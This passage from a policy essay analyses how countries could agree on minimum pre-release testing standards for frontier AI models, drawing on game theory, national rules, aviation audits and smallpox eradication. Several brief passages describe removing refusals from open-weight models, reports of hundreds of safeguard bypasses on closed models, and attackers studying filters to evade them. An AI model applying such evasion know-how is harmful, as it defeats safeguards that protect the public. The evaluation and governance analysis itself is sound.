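$$b_i S - \tfrac{1}{2}S^2 \ \ge\ 2b_i - 2,$$

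where the right-hand side is its payoff at 2. This rearranges to $(S-2)\,\bigl(S-(2b_i-2)\bigr) \le 0$, so the country accepts any standard from 2 up to $2b_i - 2$. The ceilings are 2 for Country 1, 6 for Countries 2 and 3, and 18 for Country 4. A country's payoff falls equally fast on either side of its favourite level. Country 2 likes 4 best, so it does as well at 6 as at 2, and refuses anything higher.

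The consensus standard is therefore 2, although Country 4 would accept one nine times as high. The political scientist Arild Underdal, writing about fisheries in 1980, called this the law of the least ambitious programme. An agreement that needs every important party can contain only what the least enthusiastic one will accept.

The alternative is to set a stricter standard and let Country 1 stay out.

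| Standard | Countries that would accept it | Total payoff if all four meet it | Total payoff if Country 1 stays at 2 and the others meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | All four | 32 | 32 |
| 4 | Countries 2, 3 and 4 | 48 | 14 |
| 5 | Countries 2, 3 and 4 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 6 | Countries 2, 3 and 4 | 48 | −16 |

If Country 1 doesn't join, the strict standard is worse than no treaty, because the members pay for tests that protect nobody. They would probably soon stop following the standard, and the treaty would be strict only on paper.

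The strict standard does better if misuse prevention is a weaker-link good. Suppose that each unit by which the three members' testing exceeds Country 1's adds a fraction $f$ of a unit to everyone's protection. A standard of $6f$ then maximizes the members' joint payoff. If $f$ is a third or less, they should stay at 2. If it is a half, they should choose 3, but Countries 2 and 3 would each lose 0.5 while Country 4 gained 2.5. So even a moderately strict standard makes sense only if testing above the weakest country's level adds a fair amount of protection, and it probably also requires payments among the members.

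A race raises the standard that the reluctant country will accept, because it makes having no agreement worse. With $k=1$, the four countries end up at a testing level of 1 without an agreement, and Country 1 would accept a common standard of up to 3. But each country could also gain by secretly testing less than the others, so the higher standard would need more enforcement.

### Which models need a test

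Drafters must first decide which models the standard covers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. California's SB 53 uses $10^{26}$, which is also roughly the reference point in South Korea and in Chinese guidance. According to GCSP, the Korean rules combine computing power with a model's capability and its effect on society.

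Developers can work out their computing use before training starts, and other countries have some chance of checking it because few companies make the chips. But the link between computing power and danger is loose. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals and finds that most rely on a computing threshold, although some researchers object that the link between computation and capability is an observed pattern that may not last. There is also disagreement about whether to count computation used after the initial training run.

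Moonshot AI built Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving an existing model, Kimi K3, much more reinforcement learning, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The score on a hacking test rose from 33 to 81 per cent without a new initial training run. A rule that counted only the initial run would have treated the two models as one and required no new test.

The United States uses a capability threshold. Under the June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified benchmarks to decide how much hacking ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". A capability threshold targets the danger directly, but someone has to test a model to find out whether it needs testing. A secret threshold also cannot serve as an international minimum, because other governments can't apply a threshold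 they haven't seen.

An agreement could use computing power, counted across all stages of training, to decide which models must take a short screening test, and use the results to decide which ones need the full examination. The lower the computing threshold, the more countries have a developer to regulate. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set thresholds from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$ operations, mostly because they aim to control the development of AI as well as its release. At $10^{21}$, the list of founding countries would be far longer than a misuse agreement needs.

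Any computing threshold will go out of date. The researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months, while one draft treaty has its members meet at least once a year. Governments could not ratify a new number every two months, so they would have to let a technical body change it. Reluctant governments may resist that because they would lose their veto over later increases.

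### What the tests must establish

"Test for dangerous capabilities" is too vague for a minimum standard. In the Vienna experiments, nine in ten groups met a weakest-link threshold when they knew exactly what it was, but few succeeded when they knew only a range. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, draws the same lesson for AI companies from experiments on climate thresholds, and adds that companies can't see how their rivals would respond to a warning sign. A usable standard would therefore specify the tasks, the number of attempts, how many hours testers spend trying to draw out the model's abilities, and the result that counts as a failure.

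In one government test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated network attack on average, against step 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. That average understates the risk, because the model also completed the attack at least once, and someone who has downloaded the weights can keep trying until it works. The better rule for open models is to count the best of a fixed number of attempts rather than the average.

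In biology tests, a model that cannot answer questions about laboratory work is probably safe, but one that can may still be no help to a beginner, according to Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues summarise. Righetti recommends designing tests whose results would persuade policymakers to act, such as a controlled trial of whether novices do better with the model. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead make developers provide positive evidence that a model is safe. That much higher standard may be impossible to meet for now, since Britain's AISI has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A treaty could more realistically require evidence that a model has not crossed a defined line despite a defined amount of effort to make it do so.

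The next choice is who does the testing. A developer knows its model best but has the most to lose from a bad result. Its government has less at stake commercially, but a government that sees AI as a race also wants its companies to do well. Foreign testers don't have these conflicts of interest, though the developer and its government may fear theft or espionage. Scholefield and colleagues propose an international network of testing institutes that would audit models, security and company governance, and would have the power to pause development. A less ambitious rule would let each government test its own developers' models, as long as it used the common tests and let another member's institute repeat a sample of them.

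The American framework shows some of the practical difficulties. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), developers must keep a model in a high-security environment during the review, limit their own employees' access to it and log who uses it. Officials from several agencies conduct the review, and it is unclear whether any foreign government could count as a "trusted partner" with early access. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration asked companies to submit models that are close to launch-ready. Officials therefore examine nearly the same model the public will get, but they find any problem when delay is most expensive for the company.

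### What a failed test forbids

Testing protects people only if a bad result has consequences. Under the American order, a bad result has no formal consequences, since the text rules out any mandatory licence or clearance before release. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers to reduce the risks they find and lets the European Commission demand that they restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

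A treaty could make the consequence of a failed test depend on the kind of failure. If a closed model has a dangerous capability and its safeguards fail, the developer should have to keep it private until it has fixed the safeguards and repeated the test. If the safeguards hold, the developer could release the model through its own service, with monitoring.

The treaty should also say what happens when another company has already released something similar. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's safety policy allows the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival passes a capability threshold without them. This is reasonable for a single company, because it would lose customers by holding back and protect few people. In a treaty, the same clause would let one careless release lower the standard for every member, even if the developer's country had not signed. Members could instead meet after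 an outside release to decide whether to change the standard, which would stay in place until they did.

### A stricter line for open weights

Because users can remove the refusals from an open model, tests of it have to measure its capabilities. The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the dangerous hacking and biology tasks in an evaluation by the safety group SaferAI, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark. Another group, Far.ai, found hundreds of ways around the safeguards on closed models from xAI and Google, but those companies can still fix the safeguards.

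This is a reason to test open models as an attacker would use them. Testers would remove the model's refusals, train it further on dangerous material within a fixed budget, and then measure what it can do. If its capabilities exceeded a set level, the developer could sell access to the model but not publish its weights. Özcan and colleagues make a similar argument for tiered release, with more openness as the evidence of safety grows.

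A stricter standard for open weights makes consent harder to get. If it doubled the cost of testing for Country 2 because its companies rely on publishing weights, Country 2's favourite level would fall from 4 to 2, and it would refuse any standard above 2. The treaty would then have two countries like Country 1. Chinese developers and France's Mistral would bear more of this burden than OpenAI or Anthropic, and their governments may suspect the rule has a commercial purpose. One compromise would allow developers to release weights some months after closed models of equal ability became public, which gives defenders time to patch. Open models are four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, so such a rule might burden open developers fairly little.

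#### Kimi K3.1 Pro as a test case

A standard could require developers to remove hacking material from training data, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot launched the model on 23 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the company's account of the removal frank and unusual for a product launch, but notes that nobody outside the company could check the figures until the weights came out.

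The removal lowered the model's score on the hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, erasing only about a sixth of its gain over Kimi K3. It doesn't seem to have weakened the model much elsewhere. Moonshot reports 65.7 per cent for the released model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical programming, against 58.2 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. The model's programming skill may also explain why it kept so much hacking ability, since writing an exploit depends largely on understanding code.

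Filtering could work better for subjects that are further from a model's everyday uses. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text relevant to biological weapons from a small model's training data. The model stayed ignorant of the subject even after 10,000 steps of further training on such text, and its general abilities hardly suffered. It could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Kimi K3's weak scores hint that filtering might also work for hacking. American officials accuse Moonshot of training it on an Anthropic model's answers, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that those answers would have contained little hacking because Anthropic blocks such requests, though this is only a guess about one model.

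The example shows why drafters should be careful about regulating methods. Moonshot would have complied with a standard that required developers to remove hacking material from the training data, but the same model would have failed a standard that banned publishing weights that score above 50 per cent on this test. Developers accept rules about methods more easily because they know in advance that they can comply. But a rule about results is the one that limits what attackers get, so the minimum should include it, at least for hacking.

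### What national rules ask now

The rules of the EU, the United States, South Korea and China differ on nearly all of these choices.

| | Trigger | Before release | Who evaluates | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ operations | Compulsory evaluation, including adversarial testing, and reduction of the risks found | The developer, plus outside evaluators under a voluntary code | Included |
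| US executive order and framework | Classified level of hacking ability | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days | Officials from several agencies | Excluded as of early August 2026 |
| South Korea's AI Framework Act | About $10^{26}$ operations, capability and social impact | Compulsory assessment and reduction of risks | The developer, which reports to the government | No separate rule |
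| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Services offered to the public | Compulsory checks, mainly of content | The developer and the regulator | Included |
| China's frontier guidance | About $10^{26}$ operations | Voluntary tests for extreme risks | The developer | Included |

The Korean and European laws come closest to compulsory testing for catastrophic misuse, although both leave most of the work to the developer. The EU AI Act exempts most open models from some paperwork, but not those that reach the systemic-risk threshold. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary compliance guide, acknowledges that developers can't monitor open models after release. It recommends that they focus on safeguards and documentation before release, according to Özcan and colleagues.

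China's binding rules apply to both open and closed models, but the Stanford researcher Graham Webster, quoted in The Next Web, says they target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse. A framework by the Shanghai AI Lab and the safety organisation Concordia AI includes tests for extreme risks, as does guidance from the standards body TC260. GCSP counts these as evidence that countries are converging on testing before release. The documents do show convergence, but the law does not require developers to follow the guidance.

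The American framework's biggest gap is its treatment of open-weight models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), citing three people familiar with the policy, reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework would exempt lower-cost open models. Axios added that the framework defines a covered model as closed-source and is not to be read as restricting open models already released. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that officials were preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capability. The framework was still secret in mid-October, so outsiders could not tell whether officials had made the change.

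Including open models would not have brought in the Chinese models that worry Washington most, because participation is voluntary. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). But the exemption matters for a future treaty, because the United States can hardly ask China to test open models before release while exempting its own.

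If these four jurisdictions signed a treaty that only recognised one another's existing rules, the minimum standard would be the least demanding entry in each column. It would not require tests for hacking, biology or chemistry, and it would not cover open-weight models.

### When high compliance means little

Such a treaty would probably have an excellent record of compliance. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states may keep their treaty promises because they promise so little. They were responding to scholars who had observed that states keep most of these promises with little punishment for breaking them, and had concluded that enforcement matters less than people think. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom measured the "depth" of an agreement by how far it takes states from what they would have done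 without it, and argued that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because states gain more by cheating on them.

The four countries fit this argument well. A treaty at 2 would have perfect compliance and change nothing. If all four signed a treaty with a standard $S$ above country $i$'s favourite level, and the others kept to it, country $i$ would gain

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(S-b_i)^2$$

by dropping back to that level. At a standard of 5, that is 4.5 for Country 1 and 0.5 each for Countries 2 and 3. Country 4 has no reason to cheat, because its favourite level is above the standard. In a summation good every member would be tempted, so a weakest-link treaty can concentrate its enforcement on fewer states. But the temptation grows with the square of the depth, which is bad news for any attempt to take Country 1 far.

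Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, whose view Downs and his co-authors criticized, argued that most treaty breaches come from vague wording, lack of capacity or the time needed to make changes. If so, help and clarification improve compliance more than punishment does. This argument partly applies to testing, because many governments lack the staff to evaluate a model. It applies less to the United States or China, which could test far more if they wanted to.

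Researchers have used statistics to test whether treaties change what governments do or attract governments that would have complied anyway. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that accepted the International Monetary Fund's rules against currency restrictions were more likely to follow them. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that much of the difference existed before they signed, because the governments that joined already meant to comply. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared signatories with similar non-signatories and still found an effect. The dispute suggests that treaties can do both, and that a high compliance rate is not enough to tell which is happening.

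For weakest-link goods, a shallow agreement can also be worth having if countries are stuck below their best equilibrium. If all four countries test at 1 because each expects the others to, a treaty at 2 raises the total payoff from 18 to 32, and no country gains by breaking it. Observers should therefore compare the standard with what each country required before, and ignore the compliance rate. A treaty requiring developers to filter hacking data, for example, would change nothing at Moonshot but possibly a good deal at its competitors.

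### How aviation keeps up a floor

Civil aviation has a minimum standard that most countries take seriously, and it wasn't set by consensus alone. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets safety standards under the 1944 Chicago Convention. Its council can adopt a standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of member states object. One reluctant country therefore can't lower the standard for everyone, but it can opt out by notifying ICAO that its own practice differs. In an agreement on open weights, the same opt-out would let one country's weaker standard expose all the others to risk.

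For decades ICAO had no regular way to know whether governments applied its standards, but since 1999 it has run compulsory safety audits. The auditors examine each country's regulator, not its airlines. They check whether the regulator has adequate laws, employs enough qualified inspectors and resolves the problems they find. ICAO publishes how much of the required oversight system each country has in place and flags the most serious failures as "significant safety concerns".

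ICAO cannot punish anyone, but countries that receive foreign flights can. Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has rated foreign regulators against ICAO's standards. If a regulator fails, the FAA puts its country in Category 2. Airlines from that country may keep their existing American flights but can't add new ones, and American airlines can't sell seats on those flights under their own flight codes. These limits apply even to careful airlines, which gives them a reason to press their government for reform.

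Thailand is a clear example of the effect. ICAO's audit found serious failings in 2015, and Japan, South Korea and China restricted new flights by Thai airlines. The FAA downgraded Thailand's safety rating that December. Thailand replaced its aviation department with a new regulator and made its airlines recertify. ICAO lifted its warning in 2017, but the FAA did not restore the top rating until April 2025. Mexico recovered faster. Its downgrade lasted from May 2021 to September 2023, and it changed its aviation law during that time.

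Bangladesh, by contrast, spent well over a decade in Category 2. Losing market access does little where a government lacks the means to reform or has few flights at stake. The successes are individual cases, and it is hard to know how many of the reforms would have happened anyway. Still, within months of the restrictions, the Thai government acted on problems it had left alone for years, so the pressure very likely mattered.

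### Certifying countries for AI

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023) proposed applying this model to AI. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards for regulating civilian AI and certify jurisdictions that enforce them, but would not license companies or models. Member states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could deny those jurisdictions the specialised chips needed to train models. The review by Scholefield and colleagues lists the proposal's computing threshold as $10^{24}$ operations, a tenth of the EU's.

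The design lets governments keep control of their own companies and secrets, because inspectors examine the regulator, as ICAO's auditors do. It also removes the need for unanimous consent to the minimum standard. A country that dislikes the standard can stay uncertified, but it loses trade as a result.

A ban on importing AI models from uncertified countries would be weaker than the equivalent rule in aviation. An airport can turn away an aircraft, but a member state cannot keep out model weights that a developer in an uncertified country has posted online. The ban would still hurt that developer's customers and its country's exports, which might deter the developer from releasing the weights.

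Aviation and AI also differ in speed. Thailand took almost ten years to regain its American aviation safety rating, while an AI regulator could fall below the standard and allow the release of a dangerous model within weeks. Certification would therefore have to be renewed for each release, or at least for each new generation of models, which is more intrusive than a periodic audit.

The hardest problem is the size of the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. The FAA could downgrade Thailand or Mexico without much risk to American airlines. An organisation that decertified the United States or China would be asking its other members to give up goods and chips they depend on, and both countries would know that. A certification scheme could therefore enforce a minimum standard in the smaller states that might host a developer, but how strict that standard is would still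 depend on what Washington and Beijing accept.

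## Paying reluctant states to meet the standard

Country 1 refuses any standard above 2, and nobody can force it to accept one. It might accept a stricter standard if the other countries paid it, and under the minimum rule they have good reason to do so.

### Why paying can be in the payer's own interest

Suppose all four countries test at 2, and then Country 1 moves up to 3 and the others follow. Country 1 loses 0.5 and Country 4 gains 7.5. With a summation good, Country 4 could gain by doing more itself, but here testing more at home would leave the minimum at 2, so it can gain only by paying for somebody else's testing. Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007), in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, quote the economist Simon Vicary's observation that such transfers can "involve no altruism on the part of donors".

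There is a limit to what a keen country will pay, because it may have another way to protect itself. In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, Brooks pointed out that an owner on Hirshleifer's island could build a dyke around all his land, including the side that faces his neighbour. On a square island with two owners, he would have to build three sides' worth of dyke instead of two, but he would stay dry whatever the neighbour did. A country could similarly harden its own hospitals and power grid against attacks, whichever model the attackers used, and it would not pay more for foreign testing than the hardening would cost. Cooperation is still cheaper in Brooks's example, since the two owners build four sides' worth of dyke if they work together and five if one of them walls himself in. Self-protection is also less complete for AI than for dykes, since an epidemic started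 abroad with a model's help would cross borders anyway.

### What each member must receive

Caparrós and Finus base their payment scheme on what each member would get if it left the agreement while the others carried on. Every member receives that amount plus a share of whatever is left over. If $W$ is the members' total payoff, $L_i$ is what country $i$ would get by leaving, and the shares $\alpha_i$ add up to 1, country $i$ ends up with

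$$L_i + \alpha_i\Big(W - \sum_j L_j\Big).$$

The agreement holds if its members' combined payoff covers the sum of what each would get by leaving. If it doesn't, at least one member would do better outside, however the money is divided.

For the countries with $b = 2, 4, 4$ and $10$, the total payoff at a standard of 5 is 50. If Country 1 left, protection would fall to 2 and its payoff would be 2. If Country 2 or Country 3 left, it would test at 4 and get 8. If Country 4 left, the other three would test at 3.33, and Country 4 would match them and get 27.78.

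| | Payoff at 5, before payments | Payoff from leaving | Payment needed to keep it in | Final payoff with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country 1 ($b=2$) | −2.5 | 2 | Receives at least 4.5 | 3.06 |
| Country 2 ($b=4$) | 7.5 | 8 | Receives at least 0.5 | 9.06 |
| Country 3 ($b=4$) | 7.5 | 8 | Receives at least 0.5 | 9.06 |
| Country 4 ($b=10$) | 37.5 | 27.78 | Pays at most 9.72 | 28.83 |
| Total | 50 | 45.78 | | 50 |

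The countries' payoffs from leaving add up to 45.78, which leaves a surplus of 4.22, so the full coalition can hold. Country 4 has to pay at least 5.5, of which 4.5 goes to Country 1. If the countries split the surplus equally, Country 4 pays 8.67 and still does better than it would by leaving. The size of the shares depends on bargaining and doesn't affect whether the coalition holds.

If Country 4 pays only after seeing that the tests have taken place, the payment removes Country 1's reason to cheat as well as its reason to stay out. The 4.5 that Country 1 needs to join is exactly what it would gain by signing and then quietly going back to testing at 2. Any share of the surplus on top of the 4.5 makes keeping the promise strictly better.

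### When every payer hopes that another will pay

Now suppose the interests are $b = 2, 6, 6$ and $6$. They still add up to 20, the best standard is still 5, and the total payoff at that standard is still 50. Country 1 again needs 4.5, but this time the agreement collapses.

| | Payoff at 5, before payments | Payoff from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 ($b=2$) | −2.5 | 2 |
| Countries 2, 3 and 4 ($b=6$), each | 17.5 | 17.11 |
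| Total | 50 | 53.33 |

If one of the three keen countries left, the other two would keep paying Country 1 and protection would fall only from 5 to 4.67. A keen country would therefore lose just 0.39 by leaving, and would pay no more than that to stay. Together the three would pay at most 1.17, far short of 4.5. Without any agreement each would get only 10, so all three would be much better off with one, but each prefers that the others pay.

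A smaller agreement would survive, in which Country 1 and any one of the keen countries agree on 4. This would bring the total for all four countries to 48. But the keen country that paid would end up with 14 at most, while the other two would get 16 each without paying, so each keen country has a reason to wait for another to pay.

According to Caparrós and Finus, an agreement with payments is most likely to hold when most members want a standard slightly below the group's average and one wants a much higher standard. The members just below the average need little compensation, and the one far above it knows that nobody else will pay in its place. *The Corona-Pandemic* (Caparrós and Finus, 2020) applies this to infectious disease, where a few rich countries want strong controls and many poorer ones can't afford them, and concludes that even a worldwide treaty could hold.

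Their results also qualify the argument for starting with a small club. Countries 1, 2 and 3 of the original four could not sustain a treaty among themselves, because it would yield a total of 16.67 and their payoffs from leaving add up to 17. Adding Country 4 makes the agreement stable because that country has a strong reason to pay.

Stable agreements often have less to achieve, though. If the countries' interests were 3, 3, 4 and 10, the surplus would rise from 4.22 to 5.22, but the gain from having an agreement would drop from 18 to 8, because the least interested countries would already test at 3 without one.

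Nobody has measured how much real governments care. The twenty governments and the European Commission on the first list of the September Call look more like several moderately keen countries than a single very keen one, which is the unfavourable case. One remedy is to pool the money. If the three countries with $b = 6$ decided and paid as a bloc, the bloc would lose 22.5 by leaving, because protection would fall back to 2, so it would readily pay 4.5. The European Union can act as such a bloc. In 2020 its members planned to borrow jointly during the pandemic, with all 27 securing the bonds.

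Another remedy is a clause that ends the treaty if any payer withdraws. Each keen country would then lose 7.5 by leaving, more than enough to make it pay its part. But if one did leave, the three remaining members would do better to ignore the clause, since together they would get 32.67 by continuing the treaty and 22 by ending it.

### Cash or help in kind

Country 4 could send Country 1 money or do some of the testing itself. In Caparrós and Finus's scheme, cash makes a country richer without making it want more testing, so the payment has to depend on the tests. In other economists' models, countries spend part of any extra income on the public good, so even an unconditional gift raises protection. *Weakest-link public goods* (Vicary and Sandler, 2002) uses a model of this kind to compare cash with help in kind. Cash could leave both countries better off if they produced the public good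 at the same cost, and the case for cash is stronger if the recipient can do the work at a lower cost than the donor.

Lei and colleagues tested this with 140 students at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, who played in fixed pairs for 30 rounds. In each round, the experimenters split 10 units of play money unequally between the two students. Each student could first help the other, and then both divided their money between their own consumption and a public good that depended on the smaller contribution. Theory predicted that the public good would reach 3 in every version of the game. The table shows the average level of the public good over the last 20 rounds.

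| Split of the money | Cash only | Help in kind only | Both available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25 and 3.75 | 2.42 | 2.20 | 2.36 |
| 8.25 and 1.75 | 2.46 | 2.77 | 2.89 |

Cash worked better between partners of similar wealth, mainly because less was wasted on mismatched contributions. Help in kind worked better when the wealth gap was large, partly because the poorer players consumed too much of the cash. Given the choice, the richer players preferred to help in kind even when cash would have served them better. Donors could not attach conditions to their gifts, as a treaty would, so help in kind would probably have a smaller advantage in an agreement where payment depended on results.

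The strongest argument for help in kind with testing is that it can make each unit of testing cheaper. Suppose Country 4 lends Country 1 enough evaluators and equipment to cover half its testing costs, whatever level it chooses. Country 1's favourite level then doubles to 4, and the others have reason to match it without a treaty. Country 1's payoff rises from 2 to 4, and Country 4's is 28 after it spends 4 on the help. More evaluators can also shorten a test, and delay may hurt a leading developer more than the cost of staff.

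The drawback is that donors are tempted to leave the help to one another, since several of them can help the same lagging state. Caparrós and Finus note that help in kind largely turns a weakest-link good into a summation good, where only the total amount of help counts.

### What donors could give for testing

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues proposed one organisation to set safety standards and help governments apply them, and another to give underserved countries access to advanced AI, modelled on the public-private partnerships that finance vaccines. They suggested that sharing access and its benefits could persuade governments to join an agreement, but warned that a general-purpose system is hard to distribute widely because the same system can do harm.

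That warning applies to most forms of help with testing, though to very different degrees.

| What a donor could give | What the recipient gains | How it could spread danger |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators on loan, and training for local staff | Skills that take years to build | Staff learn how to draw out a model's dangerous abilities |
| Test tasks and grading methods | A common yardstick, at almost no cost to the donor | Developers could train their models on the tasks |
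| Computing time | Enough attempts to find rare failures | The same chips can train a more capable model |
| Safeguard tools, such as filters that detect dangerous requests | Safer closed models; little benefit for open weights | Attackers could study the filters and learn to evade them |
| Access to the strongest models | Better cyber defence, research and economic benefits | The recipient could use the models for attacks or copy their abilities |

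A donor can limit the danger by keeping control of whatever it shares. It can switch off computing time in its data centre, whereas chips stay with the recipient. Access to a closed model through its developer's service is also easier to withdraw than a copy of the weights. But a recipient that uses the donor's data centre might have to run its own unreleased models on a foreign government's computers, and it would worry about theft just as the donor does.

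Access to models is probably what other governments want most, and donors have the most reason to refuse it, because the agreement needs to bring in governments that would use a strong hacking model to attack others. As a compromise, developers could give a model to defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Here, the defenders would be the hospitals and grid operators of every member. This still carries some risk, since attackers could use a list of unrepaired flaws to find targets. Washington might also have to let American developers share models abroad.

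### How the world paid to eradicate smallpox

The eradication of smallpox is the closest historical example of countries paying to strengthen a weakest link. A disease stops spreading within a country when the immune share of its population reaches $1 - 1/R_0$, where $R_0$ is the number of people one patient would infect if nobody were immune. For polio, with an $R_0$ of about 6, that share is 83 per cent. A disease is eradicated only when every country has reached its threshold. Smallpox, for example, returned to Botswana from South Africa after Botswana had eliminated it.

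In 1959 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) voted unanimously to eradicate smallpox, but they provided little money. The serious campaign began in 1967, with an annual budget of \$2.4 million from members' dues. The resolution approving that budget passed by the narrowest of margins, according to a chapter in *Disease Control Priorities* co-written by D. A. Henderson, who led the campaign. Cash donations from all donors together came to less than \$200,000 a year during the first seven years, according to a figure from Henderson that Barrett cites in *Global Disease Eradication*.

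The last endemic case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977. The Center for Global Development puts the cost of eradication at \$23 million a year from 1967 to 1979. Countries that still had the disease paid \$200 million of the total, and international donors paid \$98 million. Eradication has since saved about \$1,070 million a year worldwide, according to *The cost-effectiveness of an eradication programme in the end game*. Industrialised countries save about \$350 million of that because they no longer vaccinate, so they recovered everything the donors had paid in little more than 100 days. Barrett first estimated that the benefits were about 90 times the costs, and *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (2007) raised the estimate to more than 400 times.

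With returns like these, any single rich country could have profited by paying for the whole campaign, yet Barrett concluded that it very nearly failed. Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance* summarises two reasons: each rich country expected another to pay, and no strong lobby was campaigning for eradication. The three countries with $b = 6$ behave in the same way. WHO's dues partly avoided this problem by setting each member's share on a fixed scale, and a testing fund could do the same.

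The countries that still had smallpox were easy to persuade. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* quotes Henderson as saying that most of them spent little more on eradication than they had been spending on control. They wanted to be rid of the disease, and the outside help went into organisation and supplies. No government gained an advantage over its rivals by keeping smallpox, but a government may believe it gains one by declining to test its AI models.

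Eradication also came to an end, after which the world could stop vaccinating. Testing does not end, because each new generation of models needs new tests, so a testing fund would have to persuade its donors again every few years. That can be hard, as the polio campaign shows. It began in 1988 with a plan to finish in twelve years, and was still going almost three decades later. Its missed deadlines and extra costs discouraged donors from backing a similar campaign against measles, according to *Challenges to global measles eradication*.

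Smallpox was also unusually easy to track down. *The cost of disease eradication. Smallpox and bovine tuberculosis* (1999) notes that the disease made people visibly ill, had no silent carriers or animal hosts, and could be prevented with an effective vaccine. But a dangerous ability in an AI model may stay hidden until somebody looks for it in the right way. Health workers could contain a new smallpox outbreak by vaccinating the people around it, whereas nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. Donors also had no need to fear that a recipient would use the vaccine against them.

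### Payments that reward delay

Offering payments gives governments a reason to seem reluctant. Economists call a version of this problem the Samaritan's dilemma, where people who can count on help have less reason to help themselves. *Transfers in Cash and In-Kind* (Currie and Gahvari, 2008) includes it among the possible explanations for giving goods instead of money, since a recipient can spend cash on something else and then ask for more.

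Suppose Country 1 convinces the others that its $b$ is 1 instead of 2. The best standard for the group would appear to be 4.75, and Country 1 would seem to need a payment of 7.03 to accept it. Because its $b$ is really 2, its payoff would be 5.25, compared with 2 if it had been honest and received the smallest sufficient payment. It could make its claim more believable by cutting its testing to 1 during the talks. That would lower Country 1's payoff by only 0.5 but Country 4's by 8.5, so Country 4 would have more reason to settle quickly.

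Without payments, as in Barbieri and Malueg's model, countries probably gain by seeming keen to meet the standard. A payment scheme would give them a reason to seem reluctant, which would make declarations of reluctance as hard to trust as declarations of support.

Negotiators can reduce the reward for delay by basing payments on facts that a government can't easily change. They could measure each country's extra testing against what it required on a date before the talks began, so that weakening its requirements later would not increase its payment. They could also pay a set amount for each model tested, regardless of how reluctant a government claimed to be.

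Under Caparrós and Finus's scheme, members could also reward countries for joining by a deadline, because any division of the surplus keeps the coalition together. They could share the surplus of 4.22 among the countries that met the deadline and offer latecomers only as much as they would get outside the coalition. Refusing latecomers altogether would be a less believable threat, because Country 4 would still want Country 1 to join.

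None of this would satisfy governments that already require tests, such as South Korea's, because they would receive little or nothing for testing they already do while more reluctant governments were paid to catch up. Countries 2 and 3 receive only 0.5 each for a similar reason. Paying all members for testing would be fairer but would cost more, and most of the money would go to tests that would have happened anyway.

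### When the reluctant state is a rich rival

The money for smallpox eradication went to countries that needed it. If the least willing government is that of the United States or China, no plausible fund would match what it hopes to gain from leading in AI. Paying it would also be hard to defend at home, because a government that sent money to its main rival would be helping to fund that rival's next generation of models.

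A race also raises the payments needed. With $k = 1$, Country 1 would gain 8 instead of 4.5 by quietly dropping out of a standard of 5, because it would also gain ground on the others. Countries 2 and 3 would each gain 2 instead of 0.5. Removing all these temptations would take payments of 12 instead of 5.5. Country 4 could still afford them, but only if the recipients spent nothing on racing harder. It would then keep 25.5, compared with 9.5 without an agreement.

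A rich rival may care more about what its competitor does than about money. If the United States and China test equally, neither falls behind the other, so the most valuable thing each can offer is a binding test for its own developers. The US testing scheme is voluntary and at first exempted open models, so Washington has little to offer at present.

The United States could also offer to relax its export controls on advanced chips, which Japan and the Netherlands have joined. China would value that highly, but more chips would help its developers build more dangerous models. Renting out computing time abroad would be safer, because the supplier could withdraw it if the tests stopped. But China may not want to depend on a service that Washington can switch off.

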